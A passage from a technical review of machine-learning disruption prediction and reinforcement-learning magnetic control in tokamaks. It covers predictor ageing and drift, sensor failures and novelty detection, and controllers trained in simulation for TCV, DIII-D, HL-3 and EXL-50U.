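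The metal-wall disruptions may also have been easier to detect. They occurred in 32% of discharges, compared with 6% in the carbon-wall test, and the average warning was much longer. The carbon-wall baseline is uncertain, because an offline version of APODIS detected only 189 of the same 228 disruptions.

By 2013–14, APODIS was missing 15% of disruptions, although the wall was still metal. Retraining it on the 2011–12 discharges cut missed disruptions to 9%, but raised the share of alarms with less than 10 milliseconds of warning from 3% to 11%. As a result, the share of disruptions with a timely alarm, between 10 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds ahead, fell slightly, from 79% to 76%. *Disruption Prediction on JET During the ILW Experimental Campaigns* (Murari, 2016) reports that a simpler predictor with a single support vector machine did slightly better than the retrained APODIS.

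### The ageing effect

Rattá, Vega and Murari (2017), in *Viability assessment of a AUG-JET cross-tokamak disruption predictor*, use "ageing" for this kind of decline, in which a predictor gets worse as experimenters move on to plasmas unlike those in its training data. When they applied a predictor trained on ASDEX Upgrade data directly to JET, it raised false alarms in 30% of healthy discharges. They then trained thousands of candidates on ASDEX Upgrade data and chose among them partly by how well each handled one disruptive and one healthy discharge from JET. The chosen predictor detected all 52 disruptions in the next 564 JET discharges, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. It missed a disruption in the discharge after those, and its performance declined from there.

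The team built a replacement predictor from those 564 JET discharges alone. Over the next 1,000 discharges, it detected 91.75% of disruptions at least 10 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms in 0.99% of healthy discharges. The paper's main text gives 194 disruptions, which fits both percentages if the predictor caught 178 of them and raised 8 false alarms in the other 806 discharges. The abstract gives 52 disruptions, but this appears to be the count from the earlier 564 discharges.

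Rattá and colleagues did not retrain the replacement predictor, and its performance also declined over time. Its false-alarm rate was 8.7% over all 4,293 discharges after the first miss, which implies a rate of about 11% for those beyond the first 1,000.

### Retraining after each missed disruption

Retraining can also start with the first discharges of a new machine. Dormido-Canto, Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Development of an efficient real-time disruption predictor from scratch on JET*, treated JET with its metal wall as a new tokamak. They went through 201 disruptive and 1,036 healthy discharges in chronological order and trained predictors with the structure of APODIS only on earlier discharges.

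At first, the predictors had too few disruptions to learn from. When the team trained them on every healthy discharge so far, the results were erratic until 24 disruptions had accumulated. Training on equal numbers of healthy and disruptive discharges worked better early on, and the results became steady after 42 disruptions. From then on, the team kept the number of healthy discharges at 42 and added each new disruption. Averaged over the later predictors, this raised the detection rate from 88% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 1.8% to 3.1%.

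The predictor did not need retraining after every disruption. It probably learns little from a disruption it has already detected, so the team tried retraining it only after a miss. This reduced the number of retrainings after the 42nd disruption from 159 to 10. The predictor still detected 150 of the remaining 160 disruptions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.8%. But misses did not become clearly rarer as it learned. The gaps between them ranged from 4 to 27 disruptions, and some of the shortest came in the second half of the data.

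This method learns from disruptions that have already happened. Dormido-Canto and colleagues expect a new tokamak to collect its first few dozen disruptions at low current, where they do little harm. High-current plasmas, in which a missed disruption does the most damage, would then be new to the predictor.

Later adaptive predictors needed less data to start. *Disruption prediction with artificial intelligence techniques in tokamak plasmas*, a review by Vega, Murari and colleagues (2022), describes a collection of classifiers for JET that made its first prediction after one disruptive and four healthy discharges. Over thousands of discharges from the start of metal-wall operation, it detected more than 99% of disruptions, with a false alarm rate below 1%. The most advanced predictors of this kind can also discard training data that no longer apply.

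These were replays of recorded discharges, so every prediction could be checked afterwards against the outcome. That is impossible when mitigation ends a discharge, and researchers on HL-3 in Chengdu had many such discharges in their archive. They removed the last 200 milliseconds of each and labelled the rest healthy, which they describe as only a partial solution.

### Drifting data on HL-3

HL-3's operators have raised the current and heating step by step since the machine started. In *Implementing deep learning-based disruption prediction in a drifting data environment*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that both the measurements and the causes of disruptions kept changing as a result. Their predictor, trained on the first two campaigns, reached an AUC of 0.940 on a test campaign with 72 disruptive and 240 healthy discharges. They improved accuracy by up to 20% by training on altered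 copies of the data, using placeholders for missing signals, and building what they call a predict-first neural network.

A predict-first network forecasts the plasma's current, shape and density 20 milliseconds ahead from its present state and the commands to the machine. It then compares the forecast with what happens, and a disruption predictor uses the difference as its main input. If operators double the density on purpose, an ordinary network may raise an alarm because the value is high, but a predict-first network should not, as long as the density rises as forecast. If impurities enter the plasma and make it depart from the forecast, the disruption score rises.

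In *Augmenting the extrapolation capability of disruption prediction to extended parameter regimes*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested how much a predict-first network helps outside the training range. They sorted 3,819 HL-3 discharges by their highest current, trained on those below 520,000 amperes and tested on three higher bands, up to 1.7 million. They did the same for magnetic field, safety factor, stored energy and normalised pressure. An ordinary network lost accuracy quickly outside its training range, while the predict-first network lost it more slowly or hardly at all.

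How accuracy declined also depended on what changed. It fell steadily as current, field and safety factor moved further from the training range, but with stored energy and pressure it held up for a while and then dropped sharply, possibly because the plasma had switched to a different confinement regime. A sudden drop is harder for operators to manage, because good results after one increase in pressure don't guarantee good results after the next.

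HL-3's operators then used the network live. In one series, they pushed the normalised pressure towards 4, compared with a maximum of 3.3 in the training data, and an alarm triggered a gas injection. The system was right in 21 of 22 valid discharges, but with so few discharges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to almost 100%. In another series, they raised the current to 1.6 million amperes, compared with a maximum of 1.15 million in the training data. An alarm in this series started a rapid ramp-down instead, to avoid disturbing the wall before the next discharge. In discharge 6893, the plasma still disrupted, but at 0.9 million amperes instead of the expected 1.4 million.

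### Why the order of the test matters

Many studies divide discharges at random into training and test sets, which hides how much worse a predictor does when the plasmas change. Suppose a tokamak runs ten campaigns, each with a new kind of plasma, and a predictor is wrong on 5% of discharges of the kinds it was trained on and 25% of the others. A random split puts discharges from every campaign in the training set, so the measured error is about 5%. If engineers instead train on the first eight campaigns and test on the last two, the measured error is 25%, which is also the error to expect when the eleventh campaign begins.

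A chronological test can still mislead, because it measures only how the predictor handles changes that occurred during the test period. On JET, a predictor approved on its results from the first year with the metal wall would have missed about nine times as large a share of disruptions in 2013–14 as in that first year. When operators plan to raise the current, HL-3's method of holding back the highest values for testing is more informative than splitting the data by date alone.

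### When sensors fail

A broken sensor can change a predictor's inputs within a single discharge. Moreno and colleagues tested APODIS for this by replacing one of its input signals at a time with random noise throughout each discharge.

| Signal replaced | Detected, carbon wall | False alarms, carbon wall | Detected, metal wall | False alarms, metal wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 2.2% |
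| Locked mode | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal inductance | 4.4% | 0.3% | 29.4% | 0% |
| Rate of change of stored energy | 75.4% | 4.1% | 95.0% | 1.4% |
| Density | 82.0% | 6.7% | 95.5% | 1.5% |
| Heating power | 80.7% | 7.1% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| Radiated power | 82.9% | 7.4% | 96.0% | 2.0% |

With a faulty locked-mode signal, APODIS raised no alarms, true or false, in more than 5,000 discharges. The formula for D suggests why. If the noise moves x far from every training example, all the exponential terms are nearly zero. At a distance of 5, for example, exp(−25) is about 10⁻¹¹. Then D equals K whatever the plasma is doing, and if K is on the healthy side, the predictor raises no alarm, which to an operator would look exactly like a safe discharge.

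Later JET predictors used fewer signals. *Real-Time Implementation in JET of the SPAD Disruption Predictor Using MARTe* (2018) describes one that looks for anomalies in the locked-mode signal alone. It detected 84% of disruptions in time for mitigation. The predictor in *Performance analysis of the centroid method predictor* uses the same signal divided by the plasma current. Using fewer signals means fewer can drift or break, but these predictors have little other data to use if the locked-mode signal fails.

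Sensors may also fail just before a disruption, when heat and electromagnetic disturbances are strongest. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* simulates this with data from MAST, a compact British tokamak that ran until 2013. Its models use the last 150 milliseconds of 18 signals to forecast the plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead, and an alarm goes off if the forecast falls too low. The table shows the share of 50 disruptions detected when the last quarter of the window is missing and filled with zeros, each signal's average in the training data, or its last valid reading.

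| Model | Complete data | Zeros | Averages | Last valid readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 52% | 0% | 100% | 96% |
| Transformer | 48% | 8% | 58% | 76% |
| Convolutional network | 60% | 46% | 30% | 78% |

The recurrent network's rise from 0% to 100% detection may not be the recovery the paper presents it as, because a network that detects 52% of disruptions with complete data should not detect all of them with a quarter of the data missing. The average values that replace the missing data may be lowering the forecast and setting off the alarm, in which case the same fault would also cause false alarms in healthy discharges. The benchmark cannot rule this out because all 50 test discharges disrupted. Still, the result shows that the choice of replacement value can matter more than the choice of model.

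A better replacement is an estimate from the other sensors. When the main current sensor on C-Mod failed in the machine's last year, its operators calculated the current from other magnetic coils, and the disruption detection rate did not fall. In *FusionMAE*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do something similar for 88 HL-3 signals at once. Gaps are common on HL-3, where only 57% of discharges have valid temperature measurements and 64% have valid density measurements.

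FusionMAE compresses 10 milliseconds of all the signals from 880 numbers to 256 and reconstructs the signals from those. During training, the team hid a random quarter of the valid signals and weighted errors on them five times as heavily as errors on the visible ones. The network therefore had to learn how the signals relate. Its reconstructions of hidden signals had an average correlation of 0.967 with the real measurements, but were much worse when more than half of the signals were hidden. With 5–20% of the signals missing, a disruption predictor that used FusionMAE lost accuracy more slowly than one that used the raw data.

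The paper calls the correlation "96.7% reliability", which is too generous, because a reconstruction at exactly twice the true value would have a correlation of 1. The system also has to know which signals have failed before it can replace them. The team split the discharges at random, so the test is weak evidence of how well FusionMAE would work on new kinds of plasma. If two signals stop varying together as they used to, it could fill a gap with a value that looks normal but is wrong.

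### Can a predictor recognise unfamiliar input?

The sensor benchmark takes its task from *TOKAMARK*, a set of MAST tests. In that paper, Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues (2026) warn that learned models may "fail silently" outside their training distribution. APODIS failed this way when it lost the locked-mode signal. Its formula also contains a possible warning, because when every exponential term is tiny, the input resembles nothing near the classifier's boundary. Engineers could monitor the size of these terms separately from the disruption score.

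This would be a form of novelty detection, which measures how far an input lies from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d, given by

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average of the training inputs and C is their covariance matrix. Suppose current and density usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4. If the current is two standard deviations above average and the density two below, d² is 80, although neither value is remarkable by itself.

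A novelty detector also flags some safe plasmas, as do the anomaly detectors used as disruption predictors. And if a new wall makes the same readings riskier, a novelty detector can't detect the change, because its inputs are the same as before.

HL-3's predict-first network avoids part of the problem by checking for unfamiliar behaviour instead of unfamiliar values. But it depends on a forecasting network, which can become inaccurate in a new regime. Yang and colleagues recommend retraining the forecaster on one or two discharges from the new regime, which operators must run with a less reliable alarm.

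Another approach is to train several predictors on different samples of the data and compare their scores. If ten predictors all give 0.5, they agree that the risk is moderate. The average is the same if five give 0 and five give 1, but the disagreement suggests that the training data are not enough to determine the risk. JET's adaptive predictors combine many classifiers in this way, but Vega and colleagues describe using the combined outputs to predict disruptions, not to detect unfamiliar plasmas. Predictors can also agree when the plasma is unfamiliar. Far from the training data, several support vector machines like those in APODIS would all fall back on their constants, and could agree perfectly regardless of the state of the plasma.

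Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on the error rate instead of measuring novelty. Suppose engineers record the predictor's highest score in each of 99 healthy discharges and set the alarm threshold at the 95th lowest. If these discharges and the next healthy one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the new discharge's highest score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the predictor is poor.

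Engineers can limit missed disruptions in the same way, by setting the threshold at the lowest peak score among 99 disruptive discharges. The chance of missing the next disruption is then at most 1%. With fewer than 99 disruptions, the method can guarantee a 99% detection rate only by raising an alarm in every discharge.

Conformal prediction's guarantee requires exchangeable discharges, and drift breaks it because discharges are no longer exchangeable when operators keep raising the current or changing the wall. Rattá and colleagues did not use conformal prediction, but their replacement predictor gives an idea of the possible error. Its false-alarm rate rose from about 1% in the first 806 healthy discharges to about 11% in the later ones, so a guarantee calculated from the early discharges would have understated the later rate by a factor of about eleven. Recalibrating on recent discharges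 reduces the problem, but only after the change has begun.

Operators also need to decide how the system should respond to unfamiliar input. In HL-3's live trials, a departure from the forecast raised the disruption score, and a high score triggered a gas injection or a ramp-down. The system thus responded to an unfamiliar plasma as it would to a dangerous one. A separate novelty signal would allow a milder response, such as postponing the next increase in heating or switching to a simple locked-mode alarm. HL-3's operators limited the risk mainly by raising the current and pressure in small steps from conditions the network had been trained on.

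## How does a controller trained in simulation come to run a real plasma?

Engineers can test a disruption predictor on recorded discharges, but not a controller, because a controller's commands change what the plasma does next. The recordings only show how the plasma responded to an earlier controller's commands. Training by trial and error therefore needs a simulator that responds to any command. Teams working on TCV, DIII-D, HL-3 and the compact Chinese tokamak EXL-50U have trained controllers in very different simulators and then used them to control the magnets of the real machines.

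### Conventional magnetic control

Before a discharge, engineers calculate the coil currents and voltages that should produce the desired plasma. The control system applies these as a baseline, and feedback loops correct whatever error remains. Most loops use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

u = K₁e + K₂ ∫ e dt + K₃ de/dt,

where e is the error, u is the correction, and engineers choose the three gains K. Suppose the plasma sits 1 cm too low. The first term pushes it up in proportion to the error. The second keeps growing while any error remains, which removes small persistent offsets. The third pushes harder while the plasma is still falling and eases off as it returns.

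Separate loops control the plasma current, the radial position and the vertical position. Every coil affects all three, so engineers have to find combinations of coils that keep the loops from disturbing one another. They usually calculate each loop's gains from a linear approximation that holds only near one state of the plasma, and switch gains as the plasma changes.

Controlling the shape takes another step, because no magnetic sensor measures the plasma's boundary directly. Equilibrium reconstruction finds the distribution of current that balances the forces on the plasma and best fits the magnetic measurements, which gives a map of the magnetic flux ψ. Field lines lie on surfaces of constant ψ, and the outermost closed surface is the plasma's boundary. A plasma is limited if this surface touches the wall, and diverted if it crosses itself at an X-point, where the short-way field is zero.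 In a diverted plasma, escaping heat follows the field lines from the X-point to armoured plates.

The isoflux ("equal flux") method, which DIII-D uses, works directly with this map. Engineers choose points that the boundary should pass through. If the shape is right, ψ has the same value at all of them. If ψ at one point differs from its value on the boundary by Δψ, the boundary misses that point by about

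d = Δψ / |∇ψ|,

where |∇ψ| is how fast the flux changes with distance. With invented values, a difference of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.5 per metre give a miss of 2 cm.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe how DIII-D turns such errors into commands. PID controllers for 18 shaping coils run 4,000 times a second. A separate loop holds the vertical position and runs 20,000 times a second. It estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of magnetic readings instead of waiting 1 to 2 milliseconds for a reconstruction. The control system adds the commands from the two loops.

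These methods are usually effective, but each new plasma shape takes considerable design work. Reducing that work was a main aim of the first learned magnetic controller.

### How the TCV controller learned

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the whole set of loops with one neural network. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and EPFL, the university in Lausanne that operates TCV. They trained the network in FGE, a simulator that solves three sets of equations at each step. Circuit equations give the currents in the coils and the vessel. The Grad–Shafranov equation gives the plasma shape for which magnetic force balances pressure. Another circuit equation, which treats the whole plasma as having one resistance and one inductance, gives the total plasma current. FGE then calculates what TCV's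 sensors would read.

FGE uses two adjustable numbers instead of calculating how heat and current spread through the plasma. One sets the pressure, and the other sets how strongly the current concentrates at the centre.

Every 0.1 milliseconds, the policy receives 92 measurements: 34 from flux loops, 38 from magnetic probes and 20 from the coil currents. It also receives the targets for that moment, including 32 points on the desired boundary, and returns a voltage for each of TCV's 19 control coils. The controller does not run an equilibrium reconstruction first, so the network has to extract what it needs to know about the plasma's shape from the raw signals.

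To compute the reward, the team converted each objective's error into a score from 0 to 1. They combined the scores with extra weight on the worst one, so that an accurate plasma current could not make up for a bad shape. A second of perfect control earned 100 points. The simulation stopped with a large penalty if the policy crossed an operating limit, such as the limit on coil current or the edge safety factor. It also stopped in conditions that FGE was known to model badly, which taught the policy to avoid them.

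Training used two networks, the actor and the critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward that will follow an action. Training adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. Only the actor runs on TCV, where it has 50 microseconds per cycle, so the team kept it small and gave it no memory. The critic could be larger, and it had a recurrent layer that gave it memory. This helps it account for delays and for plasma properties that no single set of readings reveals. Critics without memory produced worse policies, even when those critics had nearly five times as many parameters.

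The discount factor γ was 0.99, so rewards mattered over roughly 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, or 10 milliseconds. The team ran 5,000 simulations in parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

### Randomised training conditions

No single simulation matches TCV, because the plasma's resistance and pressure vary from one discharge to the next and the operators cannot measure them all in real time. The team therefore gave each simulated discharge its own plasma resistance, pressure and central safety factor, drawn at random from ranges found in TCV's records. They also added sensor noise, delays and a random voltage offset in the power supplies. The policy never received the drawn values, so it had to cope with all of them. If ξ stands for one set of values, training maximises

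E_ξ [ E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | ξ ) ],

which is the expected reward averaged over the whole range of ξ.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. Suppose a controller responds to a displacement z with a correction Kz, and the plasma moves back by g times the correction. The next displacement is (1 − gK)z. If g is always 1, K = 1 removes the displacement in one step. But if g is 2, the same controller turns z into −z, and the plasma oscillates indefinitely. With K = 0.8, the displacement shrinks by at least 40% per step for every g from 0.5 to 2. However, when g is 1, a fifth of the displacement remains after the first step. And if g is 3, the displacement becomes −1.4z and the oscillation grows.

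Randomisation therefore makes the controller somewhat less precise but more tolerant of errors in the simulator. The real plasma does not have to match any one simulation, but it must behave like something within the range the engineers chose.

### What had to change before it worked

In the talk *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) lists three goals: sustain the plasma, stabilise its position, then control its shape. One discharge shown under the first goal lasted 0.024 seconds, and a later one lasted 0.55 seconds. Tracey says that deployment "mostly just worked", but adds that the team had to revise the reward several times to achieve stability and had to upgrade the simulator to get a successful policy.

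FGE's earlier equation for the plasma current suited a steady plasma but described rapid changes poorly, so the team replaced it with the circuit equation for every experiment with a single plasma.

A TCV power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time if a coil current changes direction when the requested voltage is too low. The team dealt with this fault by changing the reward, without having to simulate it. They penalised coil currents near zero, and the policy learned to raise the voltage when a current had to change direction.

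When the team rewarded only the plasma's position and current, the policy was free to change the plasma's shape. It made the plasma less elongated, which removed the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution, but an experiment that needed an elongated plasma would have had to include elongation in the reward.

### What the controller achieved on TCV

In each experiment, the conventional controller formed the plasma and handed over at a set time to the neural network, which was not adjusted after training. In the basic test, the network took over at 0.087 seconds, raised the current from 110,000 to 150,000 amperes, stretched the plasma, moved it vertically by 10 cm, diverted it, and then reversed these steps and lowered the current. The table gives the root-mean-square errors for this test and four harder ones.

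| Plasma | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | 620 A | 0.75 cm |
| Height 1.9 times the width | 1,200 A | 1.6 cm |
| ITER-like shape with beam heating | 2,600 A | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a D shape facing backwards) | 3,500 A | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points, moved from 34 to 6.6 cm apart | 500 A | 0.65 cm |

All the errors are within the team's goals of 5,000 amperes and 2 cm. The smallest shape errors are somewhat uncertain, because the reconstruction used to measure them is typically accurate to about 1 cm. The most elongated plasma was the hardest to hold. Without correction, a displacement would have grown almost threefold in 0.7 milliseconds, which gave the policy about seven cycles to respond.

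The team also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 0.2 seconds. They think conventional methods could probably do this too, but with much more design work. The experiments did not include matched discharges under a conventional controller, so they are evidence of flexibility but not of better accuracy. The training does not guarantee that disruptions will be avoided, and the team recommend separate protection on any tokamak that cannot tolerate them.

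### When a better simulated score stopped helping

In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), Tracey, Michi and colleagues set out to make the TCV policies more accurate, remove a persistent offset in the plasma current and shorten training.

They improved accuracy by changing how the reward scores an error. The score is

r = 2 / (1 + 19^s), with s = (error − good) / (bad − good),

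and cannot exceed 1. In 2022, "good" was 0.5 cm and "bad" was 5 cm, so reducing an error below 0.5 cm earned nothing. The stricter version used 0 and 2.5 cm, which lowers the score for a 0.5 cm error from 1 to 0.71. In simulations of a plasma that only had to stay still, this cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

The strict reward works poorly for a policy that is still far from its target, because early improvements barely raise the score. An error of 5 cm scores 0.1 under the original reward but only 0.006 under the strict one. Snowflake policies trained from the start with a strict reward for the X-points usually failed to form the shape. Training with the original reward first and the strict one afterwards reduced the simulated X-point error by 57%.

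On TCV itself, the strict reward did not help the stationary plasma.

| Policy | Shape error in FGE | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| From before the follow-up | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training, original reward | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training, strict reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The strict reward halved the error in simulation, but the error on the machine was larger. Each TCV figure comes from one discharge, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The team suggests that the plasma's resistivity was near the edge of the training range and that the strict policy tolerated this less well. If so, the strict reward had made the policy more precise but less robust, like the controller with K = 1 in the example above.

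For the snowflake configuration, the X-point error on TCV fell from 3.7 cm in 2022 to 1.7 cm, although the simulation had predicted 0.27 cm. The plasma then began to oscillate vertically, its boundary switched back and forth between the two X-points, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the hand-over.

The offset in the plasma current arose because the policy had no memory, so it could not add up its past errors the way the integral term of a PID controller does. Tracey and colleagues gave the policy another input, the average current error since the hand-over. In simulation, this greatly reduced the offset but slightly increased the shape errors. They report no test on TCV.

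Training was slow because FGE took about five hours to simulate one second of plasma, and a policy could practise the later stages of a discharge only after getting through the earlier ones. The team divided the discharge into three parts and started some simulations at the beginning of each. This cut the time a policy needed to reach a score of 96 out of 100 from 40 hours to about 10, and a policy trained this way worked on TCV with no visible side effects.

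### DIII-D: control without reconstruction

Subbotin and colleagues, from the company Next Step Fusion, the University of California San Diego and General Atomics, applied the approach to a larger tokamak (*Nuclear Fusion*, 2026). Their controller holds the plasma in one fixed shape and replaces the isoflux loop and the reconstruction. Every 0.25 milliseconds, it converts readings from probes, flux loops and coil currents into commands for 18 coils.

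The simulator, NSFsim, solves the same force balance as FGE but also calculates how heat moves through the plasma. This matters for the plasma's position because higher pressure pushes it outwards. During training, the critic received noise-free measurements and the true shape of the plasma, neither of which the actor would have on DIII-D. These extra inputs roughly doubled the speed of training, which took less than a day on 512 processor threads.

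The team tested two generations of controller, which differed mainly in how they randomised the plasma. For the 2024 generation, they drew the starting temperatures at random but simulated no beam heating, so the plasma cooled during every training run. On DIII-D, one of these controllers held a plasma for 3 seconds, although no training run had lasted longer than 1 second. It controlled the plasma equally well after the fast vertical loop was switched off partway through. But the beams were heating this plasma more strongly than the reference plasma used in training, and its outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall. In tests at different heating powers, errors in shape and position increased with the plasma's pressure.

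For the 2025 generation, the team took measured profiles of temperature and density, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant throughout each simulated discharge, so the policy now trained on plasmas that stayed hot. On DIII-D, its errors no longer rose with pressure, and neither changes in beam power nor an injected pellet visibly moved the plasma's centre. The two generations also used different training discharges and somewhat different sets of sensors, so the new randomisation may not explain all of the improvement.

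Across 11 discharges with the same target, the average distance between the actual and desired boundary was mostly below 1.2 cm, and the plasma's centre was mostly within 0.7 cm of its target. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally but 4 cm vertically. The team attribute the vertical error to the current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point but which they did not control during training. These statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each controller's operation, so they exclude the period just after the hand-over. The paper gives no matched results for isoflux control.

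Each controller also depends on how the coils are wired to their power supplies. Technicians can change this wiring between experiments on DIII-D, and each new arrangement needs a new controller.

### HL-3: a simulator learned from past discharges

FGE and NSFsim are slow because they solve physical equations. In *High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control* (2024), Wu, Yang and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate the tokamak. The network uses the last 30 milliseconds of measurements and coil voltages to predict, one millisecond ahead, the plasma current, six quantities describing the plasma's shape and position, and 18 coil currents. They trained it on 832 discharges recorded between 2022 and 2024.

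To simulate a longer period, the team fed each prediction back in as the next input, so errors could accumulate. If every step overestimated a quantity by 0.1%, the estimate would be 49% too high after 400 steps. During training, the team therefore replaced more and more of the recorded inputs with the network's own predictions, which taught it to stay accurate despite its earlier errors.

Training a policy took 22 minutes on a consumer graphics card. ITER will need at least 30 minutes between discharges, so operators could in principle train a new controller in that time.

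A learned simulator is limited by its training data, which covers only what the tokamak has already done. After training on plasmas with currents of 300,000 to 600,000 amperes, the network mispredicted the current of a 700,000-ampere discharge by about 153,000 amperes. Adding two to four discharges at the higher current to the training data cut the average error by about 90%. The archive also consists of successful discharges under conventional control, so it contains little about how control is lost or how a plasma responds to unusual commands, which a policy may try during training.

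*Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour. A second network learns to distinguish the policy's commands from those in 1,115 conventionally controlled discharges, and the policy earns a reward when that network cannot tell them apart. The resulting policy followed a range of target shapes and currents without retraining, but it was tested only in an HL-3 simulator.

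The 2024 controller ran on HL-3, using the plasma shape supplied by a separate neural network rather than raw magnetic signals. That network, trained to imitate equilibrium reconstruction, computes the shape in 0.08 milliseconds, and the policy sets the voltages of 17 coils every millisecond. In the first campaign, the policy controlled three discharges for 100 milliseconds each. In one, the team lowered the targets for triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is, by 0.2 from the training values, and the plasma reached the new targets in about 50 milliseconds. But many of the plasmas disrupted after the conventional controller took over again, because the conventional controller could not suppress the voltage changes that followed the switch.

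By the second campaign, HL-3 had a mature system for fast vertical control. The same policy then controlled three discharges for 100, 260 and 400 milliseconds, and none disrupted. In the first, the team froze the coil voltages for 30 milliseconds after the policy's control ended. The current and shape began to oscillate, which confirms that the plasma needed active control.

HL-3's PID system controls only the plasma's current and position, so the policy added feedback on its width, elongation, and upper and lower triangularity. It held the position about as precisely as PID did, though with a persistent offset.

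### EXL-50U: simple simulators and direct comparisons

EXL-50U, which belongs to the Chinese energy company ENN, is a spherical tokamak, a type whose plasma is shaped like a cored apple. Two teams trained controllers for it in a much simpler simulator, which treats the plasma as a rigid ring of current that can move but not change shape.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, controlled the plasma current and position. Their policy takes only three inputs, the errors in current, radial position and height, and returns six voltages for the central coil and five pairs of outer coils. Training took 30 to 40 minutes. A conventional PID loop still controlled the fast vertical coils because the policy was too slow for them.

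The policy ran one discharge for 650 milliseconds, and the team compared 300 milliseconds of it with a similar discharge under PID control. The average radial error was 0.5 cm under the policy and 1.6 cm under PID. The average error in the current was just under 6,000 amperes for both, but the largest was 32,000 amperes under the policy and 19,000 under PID. These differences are only suggestive because they come from one discharge per controller. The policy also failed to sustain diverted plasmas, which is unsurprising because a rigid ring has no X-point.

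Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to control the plasma's vertical position. In a recent series of 251 discharges there, 38% disrupted, and loss of vertical control caused 77% of those disruptions. The policy sets a single coil voltage, and its reward at each step is the decrease in the plasma's distance from mid-height.

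They compared the policy in simulation with PID and with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates its gains from a linear model to balance error against control effort. Each controller had to raise the plasma by 5 cm, hold it there and bring it back. The policy and the LQR were developed using a model of one discharge, and all three controllers were tested on a model of another. The accumulated error in the table is ∫ t|e| dt, which gives later errors more weight.

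| Controller, in simulation | Time to settle within 5 mm | Accumulated error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 36 V |
| LQR | never | 96.1 | 38 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.2 | 37 V |
| Learned policy | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24 V |
| Learned policy with integral term | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30 V |

PID accumulated less than half the error of the plain learned policy, but the policy settled faster and used less voltage. Adding an integral term to the policy, borrowed from PID, gave it the lowest error of all. The PID controller in this test had an integral term about twelve times weaker than the one the team list for the real machine, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well PID could do at its best. The team also had to scale the simulated position signal to match two recorded discharges, by 2.6 for one and 2.3 for the other.

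In more than ten discharges on the machine, the learned policy kept the plasma stable while it was in control. In seven of them, the team compared 100 milliseconds of PID control with the 100 milliseconds of learned control that followed. Both kept the average error to about 1 to 5 mm, and the learned policy used less voltage in all seven. This is unlikely to be chance, but PID always ran first, so a steady change in the plasma could have contributed. In one discharge, the policy stayed in control while the plasma current was ramped down. The plasma then drifted from its target and oscillated more strongly because it no longer behaved like the model used in training.

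### Device and simulation results side by side

The next table covers only results on real tokamaks. In every case, a conventional controller created the plasma before the learned one took over.

| Tokamak and study | Training simulator | Actuators commanded | Longest reported control | Comparison with conventional control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, Degrave and colleagues | Force balance and circuits (FGE) | 19 coils | About 0.9 s | No matched discharges |
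| TCV, Tracey and colleagues | FGE | 19 coils | 1 s | None; compared with earlier policies |
| DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues | Force balance, circuits and heat transport (NSFsim) | 18 coils | 3 s | No matched discharges |
| HL-3, Wu and colleagues (2024) | Neural network trained on past discharges | 17 coils | 0.4 s | Similar precision in position; also controls shape |
| EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues | Rigid plasma | Central coil and five coil pairs | 0.65 s | Smaller radial error, larger peak error in current |
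| EXL-50U, Xing and colleagues | Rigid plasma, updated every 10 ms | Vertical-control coils, one voltage | 0.2 s | Similar accuracy, lower voltage |

The results below come from simulation alone.

| Study | Simulated test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tracey and colleagues | Average current error as an extra input | Much smaller offset in current |
| Tracey and colleagues | Trained policy reused for a lower plasma, without retraining | Score of 97 out of 100 for a 2 cm shift, 34 for 20 cm |
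| Wu and colleagues (2025) | One policy for many shapes and currents on HL-3 | Followed the targets without retraining |
| Xing and colleagues | PID, LQR and learned control of the same plasma | PID more accurate than the plain policy, less accurate than the policy with an integral term |

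## What happens when sensors fail or the plasma differs from the simulator?

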